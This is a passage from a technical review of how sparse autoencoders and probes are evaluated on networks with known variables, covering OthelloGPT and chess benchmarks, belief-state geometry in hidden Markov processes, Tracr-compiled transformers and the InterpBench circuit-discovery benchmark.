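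In this account, the network has one variable per piece and the SAE mixes them. But the scores would be the same if the network itself used combinations of pieces and the SAE copied them faithfully. Karvonen acknowledges in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* that nobody knows the highest coverage a faithful SAE should reach, and that it may be well below 1. A coverage of 0.48 therefore doesn't mean the SAE failed on half the board. A low reconstruction score is easier to interpret as a shortfall, because reconstruction allows for any mixture of pieces as long as the latents are precise. But it can still miss information in latents that are imprecise individually and might be precise in combination.

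### What the proxy metrics missed

SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents were equally good by the usual proxy metrics, L0 and loss recovered. But Karvonen and colleagues found that the larger ones had higher coverage and reconstruction at the same L0.

They had expected this result, since a larger dictionary has room for more properties. However, both scores somewhat favour large dictionaries. Coverage uses the best of all latents, and reconstruction uses any precise latent. Extra latents therefore add chances to succeed, and those that match nothing are not penalised. Testing on new games limits this advantage for reconstruction, because a latent that was precise by luck will make mistakes there. The coverage result is also evidence against the simplest version of the combination explanation. If a larger dictionary only split the pieces into more combinations, its coverage should have been lower.

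The benchmark also distinguished between training methods that had similar proxy metrics. Gated SAEs use one part of the encoder to decide which latents are active and another to set their strengths, so that the sparsity penalty doesn't make active latents too weak. Karvonen and colleagues proposed p-annealing, which needs less compute. It replaces the L1 penalty with the sum of the strengths raised to a power p, which is gradually lowered during training from 1, equivalent to the L1 penalty, to 0.2. When p is 0.2, a latent with strength 2 adds only 15 per cent more to the penalty than one with strength 1, so the penalty depends mostly on how many latents are active. Standard SAEs trained with p-annealing were nearly indistinguishable from gated SAEs by the proxy metrics, but they typically had the best coverage.

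The proxy metrics were still useful for choosing the sparsity. Coverage and reconstruction were highest near the bend in the curve of loss recovered against L0, where allowing more active latents no longer helps much. Researchers had already preferred SAEs from this region because their latents seemed easiest to interpret.

### Nine features out of 180

An earlier report on an online forum found less encouraging results for Othello. It tested whether single latents in an SAE trained with 1,024 latents could detect whether a given square was empty, the player's own or the opponent's. Probes detected 180 of the 192 combinations of square and state well, but the SAE had good detectors for only nine. All nine detected whether a square was empty, which is the easiest state to detect because a square is filled as soon as its token appears in the record. Changing the SAE's weights and the choice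 of layer raised the number to 33.

The SAE was small, and its network had trained on far fewer games than OthelloGPT and predicted illegal moves about 5 per cent of the time. But the result differs from the later reconstruction score of 0.95 mainly because the two measure different things. The forum report, like the coverage metric, required one latent to detect one fact about one square, and even the best of Karvonen and colleagues' SAEs did only moderately well by that standard. One latent in the forum report was active when five squares in a column were all white. It fails as a detector of any one of these squares because it misses positions where that square is white but the other four aren't all white. The precision rule would count it as a detector of all five.

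In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) focused on how an Othello network computes the position. They trained a smaller network, with six layers and 128 dimensions, and fitted SAEs to the output of every attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and every MLP layer, which processes each token separately. The latents appeared in a plausible order. Many in the first layer responded to the current move. Latents for the contents of squares appeared in the middle layers, those for empty squares in the last attention layer, and those for legal moves in the last MLP layer.

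He and colleagues report that their dictionaries contained every type of feature that earlier researchers had found with probes. This doesn't contradict the forum report, because a dictionary can contain every type of feature without having a detector for every square. They interpreted each latent by summarising the 2,048 positions, out of 1.2 million, that activated it most strongly. This method can show that a latent is precise when it is strongly active, but not how often it fails to activate when the property is present.

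They also traced how latents in one layer activate those in the next. Attention layers are nearly linear once one fixes how much each token attends to the others, so the contributions of earlier latents add up. For MLP layers, the researchers held each neuron's degree of activation fixed and treated the rest as linear. In one case, they explained how the network detected that the latest move had flipped a disc. Three earlier latents identified consecutive moves along a line, attention supplied information about whose discs they were, and the MLP layer combined the three like a logical "and".

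The explanation closely matches the rules of Othello, a useful check that is rarely possible with a language model. But it covers only particular positions, and He and colleagues do not claim that the network always works this way. In another of their examples, the three most important latents explained only a small part of the activation, and most of the other latents had nearly the same meaning. The approximation for MLP layers also agreed only partly with a direct test, in which the researchers removed earlier latents one at a time. The five most important latents in this test overlapped with the approximation's top five by 0.68 on average, where 1 is complete agreement.

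### Othello's features are dense

In the later MLP layers that He and colleagues studied, the L0 (the average number of active latents per input) approached 128, the number of dimensions. They contrast this with SAEs for a language model, where a layer with 512 dimensions typically had 10 to 20 active latents. They attribute most of the difference to Othello having fewer concepts than language, but more that apply at once.

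Their L0, near 128, exaggerates the density. They acknowledge that their sparsity penalty was probably too weak and that about 75 per cent of the latents were dead. That left only about 256 of the 1,024 latents in each dictionary in use, and about half of those were active at once. A dictionary like that is hardly sparse, and its L0 is weak evidence of how many features the network has.

Still, Othello must be fairly dense if the network tracks the board square by square. Every square is always empty, mine or theirs, so a dictionary with one latent for each possibility would have 64 active latents on every position. If empty squares had no latent, the average would still be about 34. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) provide some further support in *From States to Dynamics*. They chose the best settings for eight SAE designs on OthelloGPT by combining coverage, reconstruction and two proxy metrics,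 and the eight selected SAEs had an average L0 of 219. However, the proxy metrics reward a high L0, so this is probably an overestimate too.

The density makes Othello a hard test for SAEs, which assume sparsity and are more likely to merge features in a dense system. But the test is easy in another respect, because the 192 possible states of the squares would fit into 512 dimensions without superposition. A poor score therefore can't be explained simply by crowding, and a good score doesn't show that an SAE could separate a more crowded set of features.

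### Newer dictionaries on game networks

Researchers have since tried newer SAE designs on these networks, with little sign of better recovery. The Matryoshka SAE had the best scores on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial benchmark. On ChessGPT, however, an appendix to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that its coverage and reconstruction were about the same as those of standard, Gated, TopK and p-annealed SAEs up to an L0 of 150, and somewhat worse above that. The paper suggests this is because an L0 of 150 is already a large share of the 512 dimensions. Another possible reason for the lack of improvement is that the 768 chess properties being tested have no hierarchy. A knight on f3 doesn't imply any of the other properties, so the Matryoshka SAE's protection of general features from specific ones has little benefit.

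Cao and colleagues found larger differences in Othello. They compared eight designs, each with 8,192 latents, at roughly the same L0, because the default settings had produced L0 values from 32 to 1,808. Reconstruction scores still ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. The designs clearly differed in something other than sparsity, although some of the spread may come from training, since five of the SAEs were Karvonen and colleagues' own and three were new. The best score is no higher than the 0.95 reported in 2024. Both scores come from the sixth layer, but Cao and colleagues also count blank squares among their properties, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

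An SAE should also do better than the network's own neurons, or there would be little reason to train one. Karvonen reports that the MLP neurons of OthelloGPT did surprisingly well on coverage, although SAEs were better at reconstruction. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained chess networks with wider MLP layers. In a network with 8,192 neurons per layer, the neurons had a coverage of 0.53, compared with 0.45 for an SAE with 4,096 latents on a network with a quarter as many neurons. The total number of parameters was similar. Coverage favours the larger set of candidates, so the comparison is a little unfair to the SAE, but it shows that single neurons can match board properties about as well as SAE latents if the network has enough of them. Making the neurons sparser usually helped as well, though the sparsest setting wasn't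 always the best.

Other researchers use dictionaries to study how the networks work. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) compares SAEs with probes throughout OthelloGPT and reports that early layers represent fixed attributes, such as the edges of the board, while deeper layers track the discs as they change. Several projects have moved to stronger chess networks and to transcoders. A transcoder is like an SAE but learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so its latents describe a step of the computation and not just a state. *Chessformer* (2026) fits one across two layers of Maia-3, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) replaces the MLP and attention layers of Leela Chess Zero with sparse versions.

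These chess networks receive the current position as input, whereas ChessGPT has to infer it from the moves. A latent for a knight on f3 is much less impressive when the input already contains that fact. Board properties can still help to choose between dictionaries. *Playing Dumb* (2026) trains SAEs on Maia-2, an earlier network in the same series, and checks them against 93 labelled chess concepts, because a low reconstruction error doesn't show whether a dictionary has captured the structure of chess.

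Cao and colleagues also used the rules of Othello to test whether the network's activations reveal illegal moves. They replaced one move in each legal game with an illegal one, left the rest unchanged, and measured how far the activation vector moved from each token to the next. The steps tended to be shorter than usual around an illegal move. The score for this signal is the probability that a random illegal move looks more suspicious than a random legal one, so guessing gives 0.5. The score was about 0.68 in the residual stream. Measuring the steps between latent strengths instead raised it for several of the eight SAEs, and the Gated SAE did best at about 0.75. A probe trained on labelled examples of legal and illegal moves reached 0.94. As with the contents of the squares, the SAEs make some of the network's information easier to find without labels, but a supervised method recovers much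 more.

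## Are the facts we can label the features the network uses?

Board-game benchmarks score an SAE on whether its latents match a list of facts, such as whether a square holds a disc. This assumes that the network represents the board and that it uses the same terms as the list. If either assumption is false, an SAE could recover the network's variables exactly and still score badly. Researchers have debated both assumptions since 2022, mostly by studying OthelloGPT.

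### Black and white, or mine and theirs?

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built OthelloGPT to test whether a network that predicts Othello moves tracks the board position or only memorises statistics of move sequences. They trained one copy on random games and another on about 112,000 tournament games. The top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time for the random-game copy, 5.17 per cent for the tournament copy and 93 per cent for an untrained network. When they removed all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the random-game training data, the error rate on ordinary games rose only to 0.02 per cent, so the network could not simply have memorised games.

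Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4 per cent of squares, not much better than the 26.7 per cent for a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on 1.7 per cent. They concluded that the network represented the board, but in an essentially non-linear way. If so, SAEs would be the wrong tool for this network, since they represent features as directions.

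Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but labelled the discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move. The table gives the best accuracy in any layer:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| With hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
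| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | 99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracy, 99.5 per cent, for linear probes with the new labels.

The old labels failed because a disc's color depends on the product of two variables, which a linear probe cannot compute from the variables themselves. Let s be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when s × t = 1. A linear probe would need weights u and v and a constant c such that us + vt + c is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require u + v + c and −u − v + c to be positive, so their sum, 2c, must be positive. The two white cases require u − v + c and −u + v + c to be negative, so 2c must also be negative. No such weights exist, even though the activations contain both s and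 t.

A linear probe can still detect empty squares, which make up about 47 per cent of the board on average. If its predictions of disc colour were no better than chance, it would classify about 74 per cent of squares correctly (47 + 53 ÷ 2), close to the 75 per cent that Nanda and colleagues measured. The probe with a hidden layer could combine s and t itself, so part of the non-linearity that Li and colleagues found came from their probe's task rather than from the network.

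The wrong labels would also lower an SAE's score. Suppose a latent is active exactly when a given square holds one of "my" discs. If it were scored as a detector of black discs on that square, about half of its activations would be correct and it would miss about half of the black discs, for an F1 of 0.5. A latent that is always active would score 0.42, so a perfect latent would look almost useless. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only positions just before White's move.

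Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron is a non-linear representation of distance but a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law. So whether a representation counts as linear can depend on which variables researchers look for. The better choice in Othello is easy to justify in hindsight because the rules are the same for both players, but it may be far from obvious which labels to try next in a language model.

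A list of labels can also be incomplete. Nanda and colleagues found that OthelloGPT represents which discs the latest move flipped, with a probe F1 of up to 0.97. A latent for "this disc was just flipped" would be a discovery, but a benchmark that covers only the contents of squares would count it as a detector of "theirs", since a flipped disc now belongs to the player who just moved. As a detector of "theirs", it would have high precision but low recall, so it could improve the board reconstruction score but would add little to coverage.

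### What an accurate probe leaves open

An accurate probe shows that its labels can be recovered from the activations. But the probe may have computed much of the label itself, and even if it didn't, the network may not use the information.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect when a probe's accuracy comes largely from its own ability to learn the task. If a probe identifies each word's part of speech, for example, researchers assign every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Since the random labels have no linguistic meaning, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If selectivity is low, high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the network, because the probe can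 learn arbitrary labels almost as well.

This kind of control would be less useful in Othello, which has only 60 tokens. A linear probe with 512 inputs could easily memorise a random label for each token, but that wouldn't help it work out a board, which depends on the whole sequence of moves. Random networks are a better control. Li and colleagues' probes with a hidden layer were wrong on about 25 per cent of squares in a random network, compared with 1.7 per cent in the trained one, so the probes could not have derived the board from barely processed moves. Nanda and colleagues report much lower accuracy for random networks, at most 37 per cent. That baseline is hard to interpret, because a probe could reach 47 per cent by answering "empty" for every square.

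High average accuracy also doesn't require a complete board model. After the first layer, the linear "mine" and "theirs" probes were right on 90.9 per cent of squares, which leaves about six errors per board. An accuracy of 99.6 per cent means about one error in every four boards. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports that linear probes work even on a one-layer version of OthelloGPT, which can do little to track a game's successive captures. Rough regularities, such as which player last moved nearby, may therefore explain much of a probe's accuracy.

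*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the probe was accurate but the network's behaviour was inconsistent. The networks were trained on sequences of directions through Manhattan. In one trained on random walks, a linear probe identified the current intersection 99 per cent of the time. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should accept the same directions from there on, but for about half of the locations tested it did not. Information about the current intersection was present in the network, but something else about the route also affected its predictions.

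Interventions test more directly whether the network uses a feature. Li and colleagues chose a square and changed the activations in small steps until the probe classified its contents differently. They repeated the change in each remaining layer, because later layers could partly undo it. They then compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the network's most probable moves, and counted the legal moves that were missing and the illegal ones that were included.

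The predictions averaged 2.68 errors relative to the altered board without the edit and 0.12 with it. Because each illegal move displaces a legal one, errors come in pairs, so an average of 0.12 means that at least 94 per cent of the edits produced no errors. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach, where the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network uses the board information, since memorised sequences could hardly supply the legal moves for an impossible board.

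Nanda and colleagues obtained similar results by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations. Changing the owner of a disc produced 0.10 errors on average, and removing a disc produced 0.02. Subtracting the direction for flipped discs reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network uses at least one variable that isn't on the usual list.

An intervention can show that a variable affects the output, but not that the output always depends on it. Nanda and colleagues found that, in the second half of a game, the correct legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. Yet editing the network's representation of the board in these positions still changed the predictions correctly, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. They suggest that the network has more than one way to find legal moves. Late in the game, for example, most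 empty squares are legal moves, so the network may make a first estimate from simpler cues and then refine it using the board information.

### One board model or many rules?

These experiments do not show how OthelloGPT computes the board. Researchers who examined its neurons in 2024 concluded that it probably uses a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules, but they could not rule out that it also uses a more compact procedure.

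One neuron in the second layer, for instance, is active when the latest move is A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is right if the move has captured the discs on B4 and C4, but the neuron's activation doesn't depend on who owned them, so it is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct the result. The rule applies only to this part of the board, whereas an ordinary program would use one general rule for every square and direction.

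The group found similar specialisation in how the network chooses moves. Of the 1,036 patterns of discs along a line that make some move legal, 75 per cent belong to a group of patterns that a neuron in the fifth, sixth or seventh layer detects with an F1 above 0.99. Switching off one of these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only about 1.5 per cent on average, which suggests that many neurons contribute to each prediction.

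Local rules are compatible with the intervention results, because some rules can write to the board directions and others can read from them. The dispute is partly about whether "world model" means an internal record of the position or also a general procedure for updating it. Requiring a general procedure may be unreasonable for this architecture. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board one move at a time would take as many layers as the game has moves, and OthelloGPT has eight. The network can't feed the board it computes at one move into its early layers at the next, so a set of approximate rules may be close to the best it can do.

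Many of the correct features for an SAE to find may therefore not be facts about single squares. A latent for "A4 has just been played, with discs on B4 and C4" would match a variable in the network, but the benchmark would score it as a mediocre detector of several squares. Lower layers probably contain more of these intermediate variables.

Vafa and colleagues tested the network's board model through its behaviour alone, without using activations. They argue that predicting legal moves is too easy a test. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A network that always gave the seven columns equal probability would almost never make an illegal move, because columns are seldom full, yet it would contain no information about the position.

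Their alternative compares whole continuations of a game. Two openings that lead to the same board should allow the same continuations, while two different boards should eventually allow different ones. Compression precision is how often the network treats two openings alike when they lead to the same board. For different boards, distinction recall is the share of real differences that the network reproduces, and distinction precision is the share of the network's differences that are real. The last column of the table gives the share of games that stayed legal when each of the network's moves had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced with a random legal one.

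| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games with replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 | not tested |
| Tournament games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The network trained on random games passes, which supports most SAE researchers' choice to use it as their test system. The network trained on tournament games fails, even though Li and colleagues' probes could read much of the board from it.

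Li and colleagues' best probe was wrong on 9.4 per cent of squares for the tournament network, or about six per board, compared with about one for the other network, although Vafa and colleagues write that earlier tests rated the two about equally. The compression score of zero also exaggerates the failure, because a single disagreement in 30 sampled continuations is enough to fail a test. Boards that two random games share are nearly all early ones, so the continuations are long and each test involves roughly 1,500 predictions. A network that was inconsistent on one prediction in a thousand would usually fail. The test also counts any move with a probability below 1 per cent as rejected, but a network that imitates experts should give bad but legal moves a low probability.

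The replacement test avoids the last problem because it checks only whether the moves the network chooses are legal. But random moves soon lead to positions unlike any in a tournament. The result shows that the tournament network doesn't track unfamiliar positions reliably, but it doesn't show how well the network tracks familiar ones.

Some of the same researchers reached a less favourable conclusion with another method. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, examine what a trained network learns most readily when it has to adapt to a new task. They assign 0 or 1 at random to every possible board, train the network further on a small number of examples, and record its predictions for new games. They repeat this with many random assignments and calculate two scores:

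- Respecting state is the probability that two games with the same board receive the same prediction.
- Distinguishing state is the probability that two games with different boards receive different predictions.

A network that generalises from the board should make the same predictions for inputs that lead to the same board, and should also distinguish between different boards. Both tests are necessary, because a network that always predicted 1 would pass the first perfectly. In Othello, the adapted networks showed only a weak tendency to generalise from the board and a stronger tendency to generalise from the set of legal next moves. They tended to treat different boards alike when those boards had the same legal moves.

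Vafa, Chang and colleagues point out that a probe can't settle whether the network uses the board or the set of legal moves, since both may be readable from the same activations. But their method doesn't show that the board is absent. OthelloGPT is trained only to predict legal moves, and in a smaller Othello network, He and colleagues found latents for legal moves mainly in the last MLP layer. Further training may rely on these latents because they are closest to the output, while the board remains available in the middle layers, where the interventions work. Further training and interventions may therefore test different stages of one computation. An SAE trained on the last layer could find legal moves while one trained on the sixth layer finds discs.

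In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and Llama 2. With the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time, though the error rose to between about 3 and 6 per cent when they had to predict two moves in succession. The researchers then used linear maps to align the final-layer activations of one model with those of another. After alignment, the average cosine similarity was between 0.69 and 0.97, depending on the models, data and method. They consider this stronger evidence than the earlier probes that the language models learn an internal model of the board.

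The comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion, because it measures whether the models resemble one another, not whether they represent the board. Models that predict similar moves could have similar final-layer activations without representing the board at all. The researchers also compared versions trained on only 20,000 games, which made illegal moves 27 to 38 per cent of the time on random games. The highest similarity, 0.97, was between two models that each made illegal moves about a third of the time, so it is hardly a sign that both had learned the position accurately.

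Cao and colleagues study the game's rules rather than its positions, and distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without capturing anything, and playing a move that only the opponent could make. When they had OthelloGPT generate 1,000 games by sampling from its predictions, 885 contained no illegal moves. About one move in 500 was illegal, a much higher rate than the 0.01 per cent error for the network's top choice, because sampling sometimes selects an improbable move.

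Besides their probe for detecting illegal moves, they trained one that also identifies the kind of violation. It was right 78 per cent of the time and was worst at recognising moves to occupied squares, although OthelloGPT represents empty squares very clearly. One possible reason is that the square is occupied after the move whether or not it was empty before, so the network has no need to record the difference.

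These results illustrate the difference between a fact that a probe can read and a feature that the network uses. OthelloGPT saw only legal games in training, so a variable for "this move was illegal" would not have helped it. An impossible sequence may disturb the usual computation in ways that a probe can recognise. Cao and colleagues have not tested whether pushing the activations along these directions makes the network play illegal moves, and they leave causal claims to future work. Until someone runs that test, the lack of a latent for illegality shouldn't count against an SAE.

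### When the variable is a set of probabilities

All the labels so far have been yes-or-no facts. In some systems, the known variable is continuous and has several dimensions, so even perfect labels don't provide a list of on-or-off features.

A hidden Markov process is one such system. It has an internal state that changes at random and produces symbols, and an observer sees only the symbols. Suppose there are three states, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.8 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.1. It then produces the letter of its state with probability 0.6, or each of the other two letters with probability 0.2. The best possible predictor uses the symbols to keep track of the probability of each state, and this set of probabilities is called the belief state.

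At the start, each state has a probability of 1/3. If the first letter is "a", the probabilities become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The state may change before the next letter, so the probabilities become 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24. If that letter is "b", we multiply each probability by the chance that its state would produce a "b" (0.2, 0.6 and 0.2) and rescale the results to add up to 1. The new belief state is 0.35, 0.49 and 0.16. The same letters in the opposite order would give 0.49, 0.35 and 0.16, so the belief state depends on the order of the letters.

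Since the three probabilities add up to 1, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about A, B or C. Different sequences lead to different points, and for some processes these points form a fractal. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the symbols of such processes. They fitted a linear map from the activations to the belief states, and it reproduced the fractal. The networks were trained only on the symbols, without access to the states or their probabilities.

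In one of their processes, different belief states could give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. The researchers found the complete geometry for this process only when they combined activations from several layers. Similarly, different Othello boards can have the same legal moves. A network's last layer doesn't have to distinguish such states to make the next prediction, although the network needs the distinction for later ones.

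Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues later studied how transformers compute these points in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025). Exact updating processes the symbols one at a time, which a transformer can't do within a few layers, just as it can't replay a game of Othello. According to Cao and colleagues' summary of the result, attention instead adds up small corrections from each earlier token. The intermediate quantities available to an SAE may therefore differ from the belief states in the exact calculation.

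It is unclear what an SAE should return for such a network. It could reasonably return three latents, one for each state, with strengths equal to the probabilities of the states. This agrees with the linear representation hypothesis, because the activation vector is a sum of three directions weighted by those probabilities. But all three latents would be active on every input, so the representation would not be sparse.

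Sparsity instead favours cutting the triangle into pieces. Suppose the corners are evenly spaced at distance 1 from the centre, and the SAE's offset is at the centre. The three directions are then 120 degrees apart, like those of the three features in the introduction, and equal amounts of all three cancel. For the belief state 0.35, 0.49 and 0.16, the SAE can therefore subtract 0.16 from each probability and use only the latents for A and B, with strengths of about 0.19 and 0.32 and an L1 penalty of 0.51. But a single latent that points at this belief state reconstructs it perfectly with a strength of 0.28, which is also its L1 penalty.

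The same argument applies to almost every other point in the triangle, so an SAE with more latents will tend to use more directions. Each latent would stand for a mixture of probabilities, such as "probably B, possibly A". Together, the latents could reconstruct every belief state, but their number would depend on the size of the dictionary and not on the network, which has one two-dimensional variable here. Two SAEs of different sizes could therefore both represent the belief states well but share few directions.

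This would lower the MCC, which matches each true direction to a single latent. Coverage would require yes-or-no labels, such as "A has a probability above 0.5", and any threshold would be arbitrary. A fairer test would check whether the latents involved span the same plane as the belief states, and whether a linear map can recover the three probabilities from how strongly those latents activate. An SAE could pass that test with three latents or with thirty. The experimenter would still have to know which latents belong together, and an ordinary SAE doesn't provide that information. The same problem would arise for any curved or multi-dimensional features in language models.

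## What can be tested on networks built to run a known algorithm?

Board positions and belief states describe a task, but a network may solve the task using other variables. If researchers build the network themselves, they also know which variables it computes, where in the network it computes them, and in what order.

A well-known precedent comes from neuroscience. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods of brain research to a simulation of the MOS 6502, an early processor with 3,510 transistors, while it started up three video games. Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out on numbers held in registers, and may store the result. Jonas and Kording tested whether the methods would lead to that explanation.

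First they removed each transistor in turn. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered to only one or two games because they implement simple functions, such as addition, that those games happened to need at that moment, not because they are specifically "Donkey Kong transistors". A few transistors also responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel, although the five that the paper displays had no direct role in setting it. A third method, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's, correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator (where the chip collects results), but in one game it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

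The method closest to an SAE was non-negative matrix factorization. Like dictionary learning, it describes the activity of all the transistors as sums of shared components, in this case six. Jonas and Kording compared these components with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two components followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The method recovered these real variables but did not reveal the cycle of fetching and executing instructions. They mention several likely reasons: they recorded only the start of each game, the method is linear, and it ignores the hierarchy of the chip's parts.

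### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) made a similar test possible for transformers, the type of network behind language models. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer's weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to a transformer's layers. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer can. Others select certain positions and average their values, as an attention head can.

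One small program calculates, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". It first sets a variable, is_x, to 1 wherever the letter is "x" and to 0 elsewhere. It then averages is_x over all positions up to the current one. For the input "xacx", the values are:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled network represents each letter with 14 numbers. Twelve describe the input, including the letter and its position. The other two start at zero and later hold is_x and the fraction. The network has four layers. The first and last do nothing and are present only because the architecture must alternate attention and MLP layers, starting with attention. The second layer, an MLP, works as a lookup table and writes is_x. The third, an attention layer, gives equal weight to every position so far and writes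 the average of is_x as the fraction.

A network built to run a known algorithm can show when a probe's result is misleading. A probe trained to detect the letter "x" would succeed before the second layer, because the input numbers already identify the letter. Someone relying on the probe might conclude that the variable is_x existed from the start, although the network has not yet computed it.

It is less obvious what an SAE should find, because the sparsest dictionary may not match the network's variables even when researchers know them exactly. At the input, one number marks the letter and another marks the position. A dictionary that follows the program would use two latents for "x in position 3". A dictionary with a latent for each combination would use one, and would need only 16 in total for four letters and four positions. Sparsity favours the combined latents, as it does with combinations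 of chess pieces.

Compiled weights are also very unlike trained ones. Most are zero, and each variable has its own coordinates, so an SAE has no superposition to undo and anyone can read the variables from individual activations. Rotating the activation space would hide the variables but wouldn't make them overlap. RASP also can't easily express a language model's main task, assigning probabilities to possible next words. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar".

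### Squeezing the compiled network

Lindner and colleagues compressed the compiled networks to create superposition. They added a matrix W that maps each layer's output from the original coordinates to fewer dimensions, and used the transpose of W to map each layer's input back. They trained only W. The loss penalized errors in the final output and differences between the compressed and original networks after each layer.

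The letter-counting network worked almost as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. With 8 dimensions, the letter "x", is_x and the fraction mostly had dimensions of their own. The compression dropped the letters "a", "b" and "c", which the task doesn't require, and gave the positions overlapping directions. The overlap agrees with *Toy Models of Superposition*, where features that rarely occur together shared dimensions. The input number for "x" and the variable is_x also partly shared a direction, presumably because they carry the same information.

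For comparison, the researchers compressed the activations with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions that account for the most variance. PCA did not single out the variables the task needs. An SAE's reconstruction loss has the same limitation.

Compressing a network can also change its algorithm, so that the original program no longer describes it accurately. Lindner and colleagues compressed a network that sorts numbers by calculating each number's target position and then moving it there. The compressed network's output was almost always correct, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed at about 0.8. The original used a separate coordinate for each possible target position, whereas the compressed network appeared to represent the position as a single number. If so, an SAE that found one direction for target position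 would have described the compressed network correctly but been scored as wrong when checked against the program.

### Training a network to follow a program

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, used another way to get realistic weights. They trained ordinary transformers from scratch with a loss that forces each part to play a chosen role in a program. The method relies on interchange interventions, which swap internal states between inputs.

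For example, suppose the network for the letter-counting program processes "xacx", but we replace the output of the part responsible for is_x with its output for "aacx". In the program, the same swap changes is_x from 1, 0, 0, 1 to 0, 0, 0, 1, so the fractions become 0, 0, 0 and 1/4. If the network uses that part for is_x, its output should change in the same way.

Training combines three losses:

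- The behaviour loss compares the network's normal output with the correct output.
- The interchange loss swaps a variable in the program and the corresponding part of the network, and compares the two outputs.
- The strictness loss swaps a part of the network that has no role in the program, and compares the result with the correct output for the original input.

An earlier version of the method, by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, lacked the strictness loss. Without it, if the program calculates 3x + 2, a network could have one part that calculates 3x + 2, a second that adds x and a third that subtracts it. The network's answers would always be correct, and swapping the first part would always have the predicted effect. But swapping only the second part would change the output, so the program would not fully describe the network. Gupta and colleagues found that networks trained without the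 strictness loss had influential parts outside the intended circuit, the set of parts that carries out the program.

Of the 86 networks in InterpBench, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of a circuit researchers found in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The main evaluation used 16 of the Tracr networks, each trained until it passed every swap test on separate validation data. Swaps inside the circuit had to produce the program's output, and swaps outside it had to change nothing. The trained weights were distributed much like those of a normally trained network, but the compiled weights were not.

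The networks also passed a check in which the researchers replaced each part's output with its average. They failed a harsher check that set the output to zero, because parts outside the circuit then affected the result. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but they note that many researchers distrust zeroing. The strictness loss allows an unused part to contribute the same constant to every output, and removing that constant could disrupt the network even though it carries no information about the input.

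### What InterpBench tests

Gupta and colleagues used the benchmark to test circuit discovery, which tries to identify the connections between parts that matter for a task. Each method ranks the connections, and its score is the probability that a connection in the true circuit ranks above one outside it. They compared five methods:

- ACDC intervenes on connections to find out which ones affect the output.
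- Subnetwork probing learns which parts it can switch off, and a variant of it does the same for connections.
- Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, and a refined version averages gradients over several intermediate points.

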